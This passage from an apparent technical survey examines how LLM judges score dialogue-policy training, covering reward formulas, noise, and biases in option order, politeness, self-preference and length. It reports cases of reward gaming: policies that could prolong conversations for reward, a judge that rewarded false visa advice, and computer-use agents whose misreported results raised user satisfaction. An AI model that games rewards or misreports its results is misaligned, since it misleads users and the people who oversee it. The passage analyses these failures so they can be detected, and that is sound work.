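With a threshold of 0.6, the ordinary success rate counts a conversation that ends at 0.58 as a failure and one that ends at 0.64 as a success. The soft rate treats them as nearly equal, so it is less sensitive to small changes. When the judge's version changed, the weaker form of LDPP dropped 37 points in success rate, but its soft rate fell about half as much, from 0.560 to 0.378.

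The soft rate also reflects how badly the failures went. In LDPP's persuasion tests, PPDPP succeeded in 74.5% of conversations, and a small Qwen model with no planner succeeded in 63.0%. But the plain model had the higher soft rate, at 0.683 compared with 0.635 for PPDPP. If every success had scored 1.0, PPDPP's failures would have averaged −0.43, close to "neutral", and the plain model's would have averaged 0.14, slightly above "positive". PPDPP seems to have persuaded more people but left the others less willing to give. Which result is better depends on what the charity wants.

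The soft rate is an average, not a share of conversations, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% went well. It can also hide harm. With UDP's values, a soft rate of 0.1 could mean that every patient felt better, or that 55% had their problem solved and 45% felt worse.

The average score of the final verdicts depends on how verdicts are mapped to scores even more directly than the success rate does. In emotional support, Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.798 for UP-NRPA, above UDP's 0.774. But they score "better" as 0.5, while UDP's figure uses 0.1. If all of UP-NRPA's final verdicts were "better" or "solved", an average of 0.798 means that about 60% were "solved". With UDP's values, the same verdicts would average about 0.64, well below UDP's 0.774.

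The formula contains no threshold, but the threshold still affects the result because it determines which turn is the last. For example, a patient might feel better after two turns but would need five to have the problem solved. PPDPP's rule can stop the conversation at turn two with a final score of 0.5, while UDP's rule lets it continue to turn five, where the score is 1.0. PPDPP's more lenient rule can therefore raise the success rate and lower the soft success rate of the same agent. Researchers could avoid this by running test conversations for a fixed number of turns and publishing the share of verdicts on each option at every turn. Readers could then calculate the average under any mapping.

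## Turning the score into a training reward

PPDPP pays its policy after every turn. If $v_t$ is the judge's score after turn $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if the conversation continues} \\ v_t & \text{if the conversation ends at turn } t \end{cases}$$

In negotiation, a deal earns the sale-to-list ratio instead, which the program computes from the price in the judge's verdict.

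The return for a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation. Without discounting, a conversation that succeeds at turn 4 with a score of 0.7 has a return of 3 × (−0.1) + 0.7 = 0.4 from its first turn, and one that fails at turn 8 with a score of −0.5 has a return of 7 × (−0.1) − 0.5 = −1.2.

Before the eighth turn, the reward jumps when the score reaches the threshold. Suppose that at turn 4 of a support conversation, nine verdicts are "feels better" and one is "feels the same", for a score of 0.4. The conversation continues, and the reward for that turn is −0.1. If all ten verdicts had been "feels better", the score would have been 0.5 and, under the rule in PPDPP's main text, so would the reward. One verdict therefore changes the reward by 0.6. The return usually changes by less, because an unfinished conversation can still succeed. If the score is 0.5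 at the next turn, the rewards for the two turns add up to 0.4. At turn 8 there is no jump, because a score of 0.4 counts as a failure but still gives a reward of 0.4.

The program stops a conversation as soon as the patient "feels better", so the policy can't learn that continuing might bring a higher return. If a patient feels better after two turns, the policy gets a return of 0.4. Two more turns might have solved the problem, for a return of 0.7. Continuing would raise the return whenever the solution took fewer than five extra turns, because five penalties of 0.1 equal the difference between the rewards for "feels better" and "solved". The policy gets the full reward only when a patient goes from below the threshold to "solved" in a single turn.

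### From returns to a changed policy

Deng and colleagues use the simplest form of policy gradient, a method that makes each chosen move more or less likely in proportion to its return. In standard notation, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t, \qquad R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to move $a_t$ after the conversation so far, $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size and is $10^{-6}$ in PPDPP. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less, and $T$ is the last turn.

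The paper prints the update with a minus sign instead of a plus, which, taken literally, would make successful moves less likely. The minus sign is probably a mistake carried over from the usual programming convention of minimising the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,R_t$. The printed discount exponent is also unusual. It is $T-t'$ instead of $t'-t$, which discounts the early penalties and leaves the final score at full value. This makes little difference with $\gamma$ at 0.999, where the successful conversation above has a return of 0.398 with the standard exponent and 0.401 with the printed one.

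In that conversation, the four moves have returns of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so all four become more likely, even if one of them was a mistake that the therapist later repaired. The method relies on many conversations to correct this, because a poor move will appear in more failures than a good one. It can also discourage moves that worked. If a conversation succeeds at turn 8 with a score of 0.5, its first two moves become less likely because their returns are −0.2 and −0.1. PPDPP's equation has no baseline, but many systems subtract one, such as the average return, so that only better-than-usual results make a move more likely. This doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates less erratic.

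An error in the final score affects the return of every turn. If the judge scores the conversation 0.2 too high, all four returns are 0.2 too high. Random errors unrelated to the moves cancel out over many conversations and only slow the policy's learning. But if the judge consistently overrates conversations that contain a certain move, such as reassurance, training makes that move more common.

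PPDPP also turns some of the random error into a consistent overestimate, because it uses the same ten verdicts to decide when to stop and to set the reward. Suppose that after some turn the judge would return "solved" 10% of the time, "feels better" 70% and "feels the same" 20%, for an expected score of 0.35. The average of ten verdicts would reach 0.5 about 19% of the time. In those cases the program stops, and the reward averages 0.54, about 0.19 more than the expected score. Drawing ten new verdicts for the reward after the conversation ends would remove this excess with little extra computation, but it would not undo the early stop.

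### What the reward changed in PPDPP

Deng and colleagues trained the policy in two stages. They first trained RoBERTa-large to imitate the moves in human conversations, using ten passes through the data. They then trained it with the judge's reward over the 1,000 practice episodes, on randomly chosen training cases. They also trained versions that skipped one stage or the other.

| | Deal rate | Sale-to-list ratio | Success, emotional support | Success, tutoring |
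|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a policy | 38.30% | 0.1588 | 76.92% | 69.03% |
| Imitation only | 66.49% | 0.2280 | 73.08% | 79.65% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 62.23% | 0.3354 | 83.84% | 82.30% |
| Both stages | 61.17% | 0.3376 | 84.62% | 84.07% |

Reinforcement learning alone did almost as well as both stages together, so the human examples added little once the policy was trained on the judge's reward. Imitation alone did worse than ChatGPT with no policy in emotional support, but it accounted for most of the improvement in tutoring. Deng and colleagues say this is because every tutoring case is the same kind of translation exercise, whereas patients bring different problems that need different sequences of moves.

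In negotiation, reinforcement learning got the buyer better prices but reduced its deals from 125 to 115. The average ratio understates the improvement in price because failed negotiations count as 0. Dividing by the deal rate gives the ratio per deal, which rose from 0.34 to 0.55, so the average discount on a completed deal grew by more than half.

The reward encourages this trade-off. Buying at the full listed price earns a ratio of 0, so a deal alone earns nothing, and a buyer gains by holding out as long as the better price outweighs the risk of losing the sale. Deng and colleagues don't say what a failed negotiation earns during training. Their general rule implies −1, but their evaluation uses 0. The tougher buyer earns more on average either way, 0.34 against 0.23 if failure earns 0, and −0.05 against −0.11 if it earns −1.

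The policy achieved this without setting any prices. It chooses among moves such as "propose a counter price", "disagree with a proposal" and "agree with the proposal", and the language model fills in the figure. The policy can therefore make the buyer hold out for longer without controlling how much the buyer offers. When Vicuna or LLaMA 2 wrote the buyer's sentences instead of ChatGPT, the ratio was higher and the deal rate lower, so part of the result depends on how readily the underlying model compromises.

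All these figures come from the same judge that supplied the reward. As a separate check, three annotators compared PPDPP's responses with those of three other methods on 100 conversations from the support and negotiation tasks. They preferred PPDPP overall in every comparison, by margins ranging from 27% vs. 21% to 62% vs. 4%. These comparisons didn't include the imitation-only policy, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

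### Paying for every turn

DialogXpert uses the judge's score after every turn, where PPDPP replaces all but the last with a fixed penalty. Its small network learns to predict $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that will follow from choosing move $a$ at point $s$ in the conversation. Rakib and colleagues store each turn as a record of the situation, the move, the judge's reward and the resulting situation. They then train the network on random batches of these records, adjusting $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards the target

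$$y = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The target is the reward for this turn plus the network's own estimate of the highest total reward available from later turns. This method, called Q-learning, lets the network learn from a conversation before it ends.

Both the reward and the maximum in the formula can add noise to the network's training targets. An error in $r_t$ shifts the target for that turn, and it stays in the stored record, so training may repeat it many times. Random errors average out across many similar turns, because the network minimises squared error and so learns the mean. The maximum is more of a problem because it favours estimates that are too high. Suppose four moves are all worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The highest of the four is 0.6 unless all are too low, so the maximum averages about 0.59. This overestimate then enters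 the targets for earlier turns.

With Vicuna 13B, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 87.5% to 96.5% in emotional support and from 88.3% to 98.8% in tutoring. In negotiation, the deal rate rose from 75.6% to 94.2% and the ratio from 0.35 to 0.38. The judge was less reliable than these rates suggest. Rakib and colleagues report that it sometimes ended support conversations too early and sometimes let lessons continue after the student had reached the goal. Four annotators compared 20 of DialogXpert's support conversations with PPDPP's and preferred DialogXpert overall by 51% to 41%.

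Using the score itself as the reward at every turn could also teach the policy to prolong conversations, a risk that PPDPP's penalty avoids. With a threshold of 0.5, a conversation that stays at 0.4 for seven turns and reaches 0.5 on the eighth would earn a total reward of 3.3, while one that solves the problem in the first turn would earn 1.0. The policy would then maximize its reward by keeping the patient slightly below the threshold. DialogXpert's policy evidently did not learn to do this, since its conversations became shorter with training, from 5.1 to 2.9 turns in negotiation.

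Rewarding the change in the score removes the incentive to prolong the dialogue. If the scores after each of four turns are −0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the changes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. They add up to 1.2, the difference between the last score and the first, and staying at 0.3 for another five turns would add nothing. Errors in the intermediate scores also cancel in the total. If the judge scores the third turn 0.2 too high, one change is 0.2 too large and the next is 0.2 too small.

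Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply a classical theorem to this kind of reward. They start with a task that already has a true reward and add $\gamma v_{t+1} - v_t$ at each step, where $v$ is a language model's estimate of progress. Because the added terms cancel across steps, the best policy for the original task remains the best however wrong the estimates are, though bad estimates can slow learning. They checked this on a problem with three states, using estimates 10 to 20 times as large as the true reward.

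The guarantee doesn't cover PPDPP's support task, because the judge's score is the only reward there and there is no other reward to preserve. The proof also assumes that the process never ends, so discounting removes the last term. Because conversations do end, the program would have to set the final $v$ to 0 for the terms to cancel completely. The method suits tasks with a computable outcome, such as a sale price. A judge could then reward the buyer for progress during the negotiation, and its mistakes would not change which bargaining strategy is best.

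### Scoring recorded conversations

In LDPP, He and colleagues used the judge before training began. They had ChatGPT classify the state of the conversation ten times after every turn in 10,717 recorded support conversations, and the average became the reward for that turn. For persuasion, they had only 817 human conversations and used ChatGPT to extend the set to 5,579. Training involves no simulated user, and the planner never tries out its own moves.

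The scores serve two purposes. The planner first learns to imitate only the turns that scored above a cutoff, since the records contain many poor replies. It then learns from all the turns, but gives each one the weight

$$w = \exp\big(\tau\,(Q - V)\big)$$

where $V$ is a network's estimate of how well the conversation was likely to go before the reply, and $Q$ is the estimate once the reply is known. The constant $\tau$ (not the temperature here) controls how selective the planner is. With $\tau$ at 1, a reply that improved the outlook by 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, and one that worsened it by 0.5 gets 0.61. The planner therefore imitates the good reply nearly three times as strongly, but it still imitates the bad one a little.

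Random errors raise the average weight in this formula, because overestimating a reply raises its weight more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If a neutral reply is equally likely to look 0.5 better or 0.5 worse than it is, its average weight is 1.13 instead of 1. This would be harmless if every kind of reply had equally noisy scores. But if the judge is less consistent about advice than about questions, for example, the planner will imitate advice somewhat too often. The networks for $Q$ and $V$ smooth out part of this noise before it enters the formula, because they fit many turns at once.

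Because the planner learns only from fixed records, it can't search for conversations that the judge scores wrongly. But He and colleagues scored each turn only once, so a scoring mistake stays in the data through every pass, with no new conversations to correct it.

The weighted stage raised the success rate by 28 points in emotional support and by 22.5 points in persuasion. Leaving out the earlier filtered stage lowered it by only about four points in each. On support conversations, annotators preferred LDPP to PPDPP overall by 68% to 10%. But at identifying the patient's problem, which the reward had left out, they rated LDPP worse than an ordinary fine-tuned model, by 32% to 6%. He and colleagues noticed that LDPP tended to offer suggestions soon after the patient's introduction instead of asking for details. They think this may help the success rate while making the conversations worse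 in practice, and they suggest designing a reward that addresses this.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, designed such a reward for a program that questions patients before recommending medicine. They worked from 2,000 recorded conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists what the pharmacist still went on to find out. The judge then compares the program's question with the list, and gives 1.0 if it aims precisely at one of the items, 0.5 if it is merely relevant and 0 otherwise. The program must also decide whether to continue or stop, and the two parts combine as

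$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a)$$

plus a term for format and length. $R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop matches the pharmacist's and 0 if it doesn't, $R_a$ is the grade for the question, and $\beta$ sets how much the question counts. With $\beta$ at 1, a precise question at the right time earns 2, an irrelevant one earns 1, and any question after the pharmacist would have stopped earns nothing.

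This judge's task is easier than PPDPP's because it only compares a question with a list. Nobody has to choose a threshold, because the program learns when to stop from the pharmacists. Wei and colleagues also adjusted the judge's prompt until its grades were close to a small set of human grades. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model asked more than three times as many precisely aimed questions and ended conversations correctly over 92% of the time. However, the reward treats the pharmacist's questions as the right ones, so a useful question that the pharmacist did not ask earns no more than 0.5.

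### One judgement at the end

*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (September 2026) presents CSTPO, which judges a conversation only after it is over, so a misjudged score can't end it early. Conversations end naturally or after 30 turns, with a check for repetition from turn 13. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then reads the whole transcript three times and fills in a short form, which a fixed formula converts into a reward between 0 and 1.

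In emotional support, the form rates the improvement in the patient's mood ($E$) and how practical the patient's plan is ($A$), each from 0 to 4, and the reward is $(E+A)/8$. This separates two things that PPDPP's four options mix. In persuasion, the reward is 1 for a voluntary promise that still stands at the end and 0 otherwise. In negotiation, it is the sale-to-list ratio, limited to between 0 and 1, so the buyer gains nothing by pushing the price below its target.

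The form also determines how much one mistake affects the reward. The program averages the three readings of each rating, so if one reading is a point too high, the reward rises by only 0.04. For yes-or-no items, it takes a majority vote. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but a wrong vote changes the reward for persuasion by a full point.

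A conversation can last up to 30 turns but gets only one reward, so it is hard to tell which turn deserves the credit. CSTPO addresses this by training two value networks. One estimates the final reward before the agent chooses a strategy, and the other estimates it after the choice but before the agent writes the sentence. CSTPO credits the strategy with the actual reward minus the first estimate, and the wording with the actual reward minus the second. If the judge is equally lenient about every conversation, the estimates rise with the rewards and the credit stays the same.

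To get better estimates, the program replays a conversation from selected points. At each point it tries two strategies with two wordings each, and credits the chosen strategy with the average result of its two wordings. This reduces the influence of one lucky phrase or one mistaken judgement, but it takes many judgements. In emotional support, each training case produces 13 endings. With 10 cases per step, 250 steps and three judgements of each ending, a run needs 97,500 judgements, about twice the estimate for PPDPP's support task.

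Training raised the average reward of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.582 to 0.624 in emotional support, from 0.420 to 0.460 in persuasion and from 0.440 to 0.491 in negotiation. When the researchers used a single shared value network instead of two, training lowered it to 0.549, 0.380 and 0.389. Both versions used the same judge and formulas, so a sound reward isn't enough if training credits the wrong parts of the conversation.

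The same tests suggest that PPDPP's policy may add little today. With GPT-5.5 writing the agent's sentences, PPDPP scored 0.585, 0.430 and 0.489 on the three tasks, while GPT-5.5 with no policy scored 0.601, 0.450 and 0.484. Having a policy choose moves from a fixed list helped a 2023 model a great deal, but a current model seems to choose about as well by itself.

The judge can misread a dialogue even when it sees the finished transcript. In one negotiation, the seller accepted $3,000 on condition that an inspection went well, and repeated the condition in the last message, but the judge recorded a deal and the buyer received a reward of 0.766. In one support conversation, the agent confidently told an American graduate that they qualified for a British working visa. The graduate cheered up and made a plan to apply, and the conversation received the full reward of 1.0. The reward formula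 doesn't account for whether the advice was true, and the researchers note that someone would need to verify the visa claims.

### Comparing conversations within a group

Many recent systems, including the one that Wei and colleagues trained, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It needs no value network. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and training compares them with one another. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, gives the usual formula for the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$:

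$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's own score, $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A judge that scores the whole group 0.2 too high doesn't change the advantages, because the mean rises by the same amount. But the order within the group matters, and *GRRM* points out that a judge that ranks two responses the wrong way round pushes the model in the wrong direction.

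Dividing by the standard deviation gives small differences in score as much weight as large ones. Scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. So if four conversations are equally good, the judge's random errors alone will produce updates of the normal size.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often such errors reverse the sign of an advantage. Consider a response whose true score is one standard deviation, $s$, from the group's mean. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$, the chance that its advantage has the right sign works out as

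$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to groups of eight conversations. It assumes the noise of a judge that answers "solved" 40% of the time and "feels better" otherwise, which is 0.245 for a single verdict.

| Verdicts per score | True scores spread by 0.3 | True scores spread by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67% |
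| 3 | 99% | 78% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

One verdict is enough when the conversations in a group differ a lot. When they are similar, a third of the updates for such a response would point the wrong way, and ten verdicts would be worth the extra computation. A policy's conversations often become more alike as it improves, so the number of verdicts that was enough at the start of training may be too low later.

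At the extreme, the judge gives every conversation in the group the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a constant judge score adds nothing to the ranking within a group, and warns that a prompted judge that rates nearly everything alike has almost the same effect. With a yes-or-no reward, identical scores become common once a policy succeeds most of the time. If 97% of conversations succeed, 78% of groups of eight contain only successes, and the model learns nothing from them.

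Yes-or-no rewards also magnify rare mistakes. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) gives the formula for such rewards, whose standard deviation depends only on the share of successes, $\bar r$. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\bar r)/\bar r}$. If four conversations in a group of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If all eight fail but the judge passes one by mistake, that false completion gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. False completions therefore have the most influence on hard cases, where the policy has no real successes to learn from. A designer can limit the damage by drawing extra verdicts whenever a group contains a single success, or by not dividing by the standard deviation, which would reduce the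 false completion's advantage to 0.875.

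## Biases that repeated sampling leaves in place

PPDPP samples ten verdicts from one model with one prompt, so any bias in the model or prompt towards a wrong answer affects all ten and remains in their average.

Much of the research on such biases concerns judges that see two answers and pick the better one, whereas a dialogue judge reads one conversation and picks a description from a list. The same model can give different results on the two tasks, so a bias measured in comparisons may be weaker, stronger or absent when the judge reads a single conversation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models both score answers one at a time and compare them in pairs. When the answers differed clearly in quality, the scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of pairs for the best model, GPT-5-Chat. When the answers were similar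 in quality, agreement fell to 41.5%, perhaps partly because similar answers often get equal scores.

### Contradictions at every temperature

Feng and colleagues designed a test of judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and may declare a tie. If it picks the first answer in one order, it should pick the second when the answers are swapped. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts contradict each other. Another is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking of the six answers. Six models of different strengths wrote the answers in the easy version of the test, while a single model wrote all six in the hard version.

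The researchers ran two judges at five temperatures. The table shows the share of contradictory pairs.

| Judge and version | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 12.3% | 13.3% | 12.6% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 37.9% | 37.8% | 37.9% | 37.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, easy | 16.0% | 16.1% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, hard | 40.5% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 41.2% | 41.5% |

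The ranking measure hardly moved either. For Qwen3-4B on the hard version, it stayed between 5.93 and 5.98.

If random sampling caused the contradictions, they would be rare at 0.1 and much more common at 0.9. In a separate check, Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons twenty times each and estimated at most a 3% chance that a verdict differs from the usual one for its pair. At that rate, random variation would make the two verdicts contradict each other on at most about 6% of pairs, so most of the 38% must come from the order of the answers. Averaging ten verdicts from one order would reduce the random variation, but it would not correct a verdict that reverses when the answers swap places.

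This evidence is limited for a dialogue judge because it comes from pairwise comparisons, and the temperature test covers only two models from one family, at temperatures below PPDPP's 1.1. It also measures contradiction, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Stronger models were not reliably more consistent. At the default temperature, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25.0% of the hard pairs, the lowest share of the thirteen models, but GPT-5-Chat did so on 43.6%, more often than the small Qwen3-4B. Human annotators contradicted one another on 33.2%, but different people judged the two orders, so that figure includes ordinary disagreement.

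### The order and labels of the options

A judge that reads a single conversation still chooses its score from a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list affects the choice. Six open-weight models rated single texts, such as stories, summaries and chatbot replies, by choosing one of five scores, each with a description. Each model rated every text ten times, with the scores in a different order each time, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that responded only to the content would choose each position 20% of the time.

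On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, 27.8% to 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. For all six judges, the bias was about as strong at temperature 1.0 as at 0. This agrees with what Feng and colleagues found, and it comes from judging single texts, which is much closer to judging one conversation.

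PPDPP's prompt lists "solved" last in emotional support and "deal" first in negotiation. A judge that favours the last option would therefore tend to mark emotional support dialogues as solved when they aren't, and to miss deals in negotiation. The bias can persist even with only two options, as in negotiation. Gemma-3-27B's result with two options implies that it chose its favoured position about 59% of the time instead of 50%. For most of the judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options.

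A designer can run the same test on saved transcripts. Four options have eight suitable orders: the four rotations of the original list and the four rotations of the reversed list. With 100 transcripts, that gives 800 verdicts, and each position should receive about 200. Comparing the average score in the original order with the average over all eight also shows how much the order changes the reward.

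If the prompt labels the options with letters, the designer should shuffle the letters separately from the sentences. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that all nine judges in a comparison task favoured answer A, even though the prompt warned against such bias. But the answer labelled A normally also comes first in such prompts, so we can't tell from this result whether the judges favoured the letter or the position.

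The obvious remedy is to change the order between calls. Xu and colleagues measured how much this improved the correlation with human ratings on stories and summaries. Three different orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. That figure is probably too low for PPDPP, because the judges in the study ran at temperature 0, where repeated readings are nearly identical. At PPDPP's temperature of 1.1, repeated readings would at least recover the judge's intermediate scores. Changing the order helped mainly the strongly biased judges. It beat repetition in eight of twelve combinations of judge and dataset, with no reliable difference in the other four. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

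Each order needs its own request, which increases the cost. At the prices and lengths assumed earlier for GPT-5.4, taking three verdicts from each of four rotations would cost about $46 over 8,000 turns, compared with $20 for ten verdicts in one request.

The threshold may need to change too. Suppose the judge recognises a real agreement in 95% of readings when "deal" comes first and in 60% when it comes second. Ten verdicts would be unanimous 60% of the time if "deal" always came first, but only 6% of the time if five were taken in each order, so a rule that requires unanimity would then miss almost every deal. PPDPP's rule would treat a split between the two orders as a failed negotiation, even though the split is useful information.

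Changing the instructions worked less well. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to ignore the order of the options, the position effect stayed at 99% of its original strength. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it to 92%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, helped most, reducing it to 66%. PPDPP's negotiation prompt already has one example of each answer, but its other two prompts have none.

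Order also matters when one prompt asks for several ratings. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This could affect CSTPO, whose form for emotional support rates both the patient's mood and plan. Asking for each rating in a separate call would remove this effect but double the number of requests.

### The wording of the question

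Yagubyan tested two prompts with the same meaning on two small OpenAI judges. The judges compared pairs of answers to ten tasks, twenty times with each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 25% of cases. The answers were nearly equal in quality, so rerunning the same prompt might also have changed some of those majorities.

Judgments of single items seem less sensitive to the wording of the question, at least on average. Kohli asked nine judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Rewording the question raised the accuracy of their majority vote only from 72.0% to 72.5%. Individual verdicts can still change while the accuracy stays the same, and judging how two short sentences relate leaves less room for interpretation than answering "Has the Patient's issue been solved?"

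The effect of a prompt also depends on the judge. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, set out to test 37 models with five types of judge prompt. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on single outputs, such as whether an answer encouraged harm. No prompt type was best for every model, so a team that replaces its judge should test the wording again.

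A designer can measure the effect in a dialogue system by scoring the same transcripts with three or four versions of the question. One version should reverse the question, such as by asking whether the issue is still unresolved. A judge that tends to answer "yes" will then label some conversations both solved and unresolved. If the average scores differ between versions by more than sampling error, at least one version is biased, though the test can't show which.

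The ten verdicts can be split among several wordings of the prompt, as well as several orders. This cancels effects specific to one wording, but not a misunderstanding that occurs with all of them. Defining "solved" in the prompt may help more. When Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, contradictory pairs fell by 16.1%. They conclude that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. That finding comes from comparisons, but a judge without a fixed definition could also apply one standard to a grieving patient and another to an anxious one.

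### Politeness mistaken for success

People often thank someone who has not solved their problem. A judge that treats thanks as evidence of success will be lenient in every sample.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested how well judgements of whole conversations match real outcomes. Simulated customers asked 25 versions of customer-service agents for help with retail orders and airline bookings. The outcome labels came mostly from a program that checked the database and the agent's actions. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the conversations in two roles. As a shopper, it read only the words and rated how satisfying the conversation felt. As a supervisor, it also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and rated mainly whether the agent followed policy and resolved the task. Three people separately rated satisfaction on a sample of 150 transcripts with a higher proportion of failures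 than the full set.

| Rating | Failures among conversations rated well | Failures among all conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Judge as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |
| Human panel, satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |

The last column is the chance that a successful conversation gets a higher rating than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Satisfaction ratings carried almost no information about success, whether a model or a person gave them. The supervisor's rating was much more informative, but its prompt changed both the question and the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

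PPDPP's emotional support judge answers a question about the outcome, as the supervisor does. But it has only text to go on, like the shopper, because no database shows whether a patient's problem has been solved.

A normal ending is also poor evidence that a conversation reached its goal. Of 1,485 failed conversations in the study, 96.5% ended normally. A program that checks whether a conversation was cut off takes almost no compute, but it would catch only the other 3.5%.

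An agent's false report of success can also raise satisfaction. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks on a computer for users with different personalities. In one group of 205 runs that fell short, satisfaction was higher when the agent had misreported the result. Yet 25.9% of the 646 fully successful runs for these users received a satisfaction rating of 3 or lower out of 5.

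To test for this bias, a designer can take conversations that people have marked as unsolved and add a courtesy such as "Thank you for your time" to the last reply. The courtesy gives no information about the problem, so the score should not change. "Thank you, that helps" would be a worse test, because it is some evidence that the patient feels better.

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) deals with the problem in two ways. Its simulated users end a finished conversation with a scripted line of thanks, and the judge's prompt instructs it not to count that line as evidence of satisfaction. A program determines task success separately, by checking that the agent made the reservation with the correct details. The separate check matters because a user can say the closing line without having asked for a reservation.

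Telling the judge to ignore thanks may work no better than telling it to ignore the order of the options. Deleting courtesies before the judge reads the transcript is more reliable, but it can remove real evidence when a patient's thanks mentions what has changed. In emotional support, the designer could instead ask the judge what the patient now intends to do, or which part of the original problem remains. Those questions are harder to answer from politeness alone, although a patient can also agree to a plan out of politeness.

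### Text from the judge's own family

A judge may give higher scores to text from its own model or a closely related one. Xu and colleagues cite one explanation, from Wataoka and colleagues, that language models give higher scores to text they predict well, and that a model predicts its own text unusually well.

Many measurements of this bias come from comparisons, but Bodhwani and colleagues measured it on single conversations. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score the same transcripts on a seven-point scale. The difference between the judges' scores on agents built with Claude models, minus the difference on all other agents, was

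$$(O_{Claude} - G_{Claude}) - (O_{other} - G_{other}) = 0.75$$

where $O$ and $G$ are the average scores from Opus and GPT-5.5. Subtracting the second difference removes general strictness, which matters because GPT-5.5 scored about 0.8 points lower overall. The result doesn't show that Opus was responsible for the whole 0.75. GPT-5.5 may have underrated Claude's agents or favoured the OpenAI agents in the other group.

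A difference of 0.75 is an eighth of the range from 1 to 7. An eighth of PPDPP's range from −1 to 1 is 0.25, which would raise a conversation that deserves 0.3 above the threshold of 0.5. This conversion is rough because the tasks differ. In PPDPP, the same version of ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversation and judged it, so any such preference would affect every training conversation. If it raised all the scores equally, the ranking of the policy's moves would stay the same, but conversations would end too early. In the customer-service study, the preference did not change the ranking of the agents.

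To use the same calculation as a test, a designer has two model families write the agent's sentences for the same cases, then scores every conversation with a judge from each family. The simulated user should stay the same throughout, because its text could also trigger the preference. The usual remedy is to use a judge from a family that wrote neither side of the conversation. The new judge will differ in strictness, so the old threshold may no longer fit.

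### Length and fluency

Judges can mistake a long or polished reply for a helpful one. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured longer answers, as do Feng and colleagues. Those studies concern answers rather than conversations, and they are a weak basis for estimating how large the effect is in PPDPP, where the therapist writes one short sentence per turn.

Length is also a poor guide to success. In one test by Bodhwani and colleagues, which compared 12 versions of an agent, neither conversation length nor cost correlated significantly with the real success rate. A judge that rewards length would therefore add error even if longer conversations were slightly better on average.

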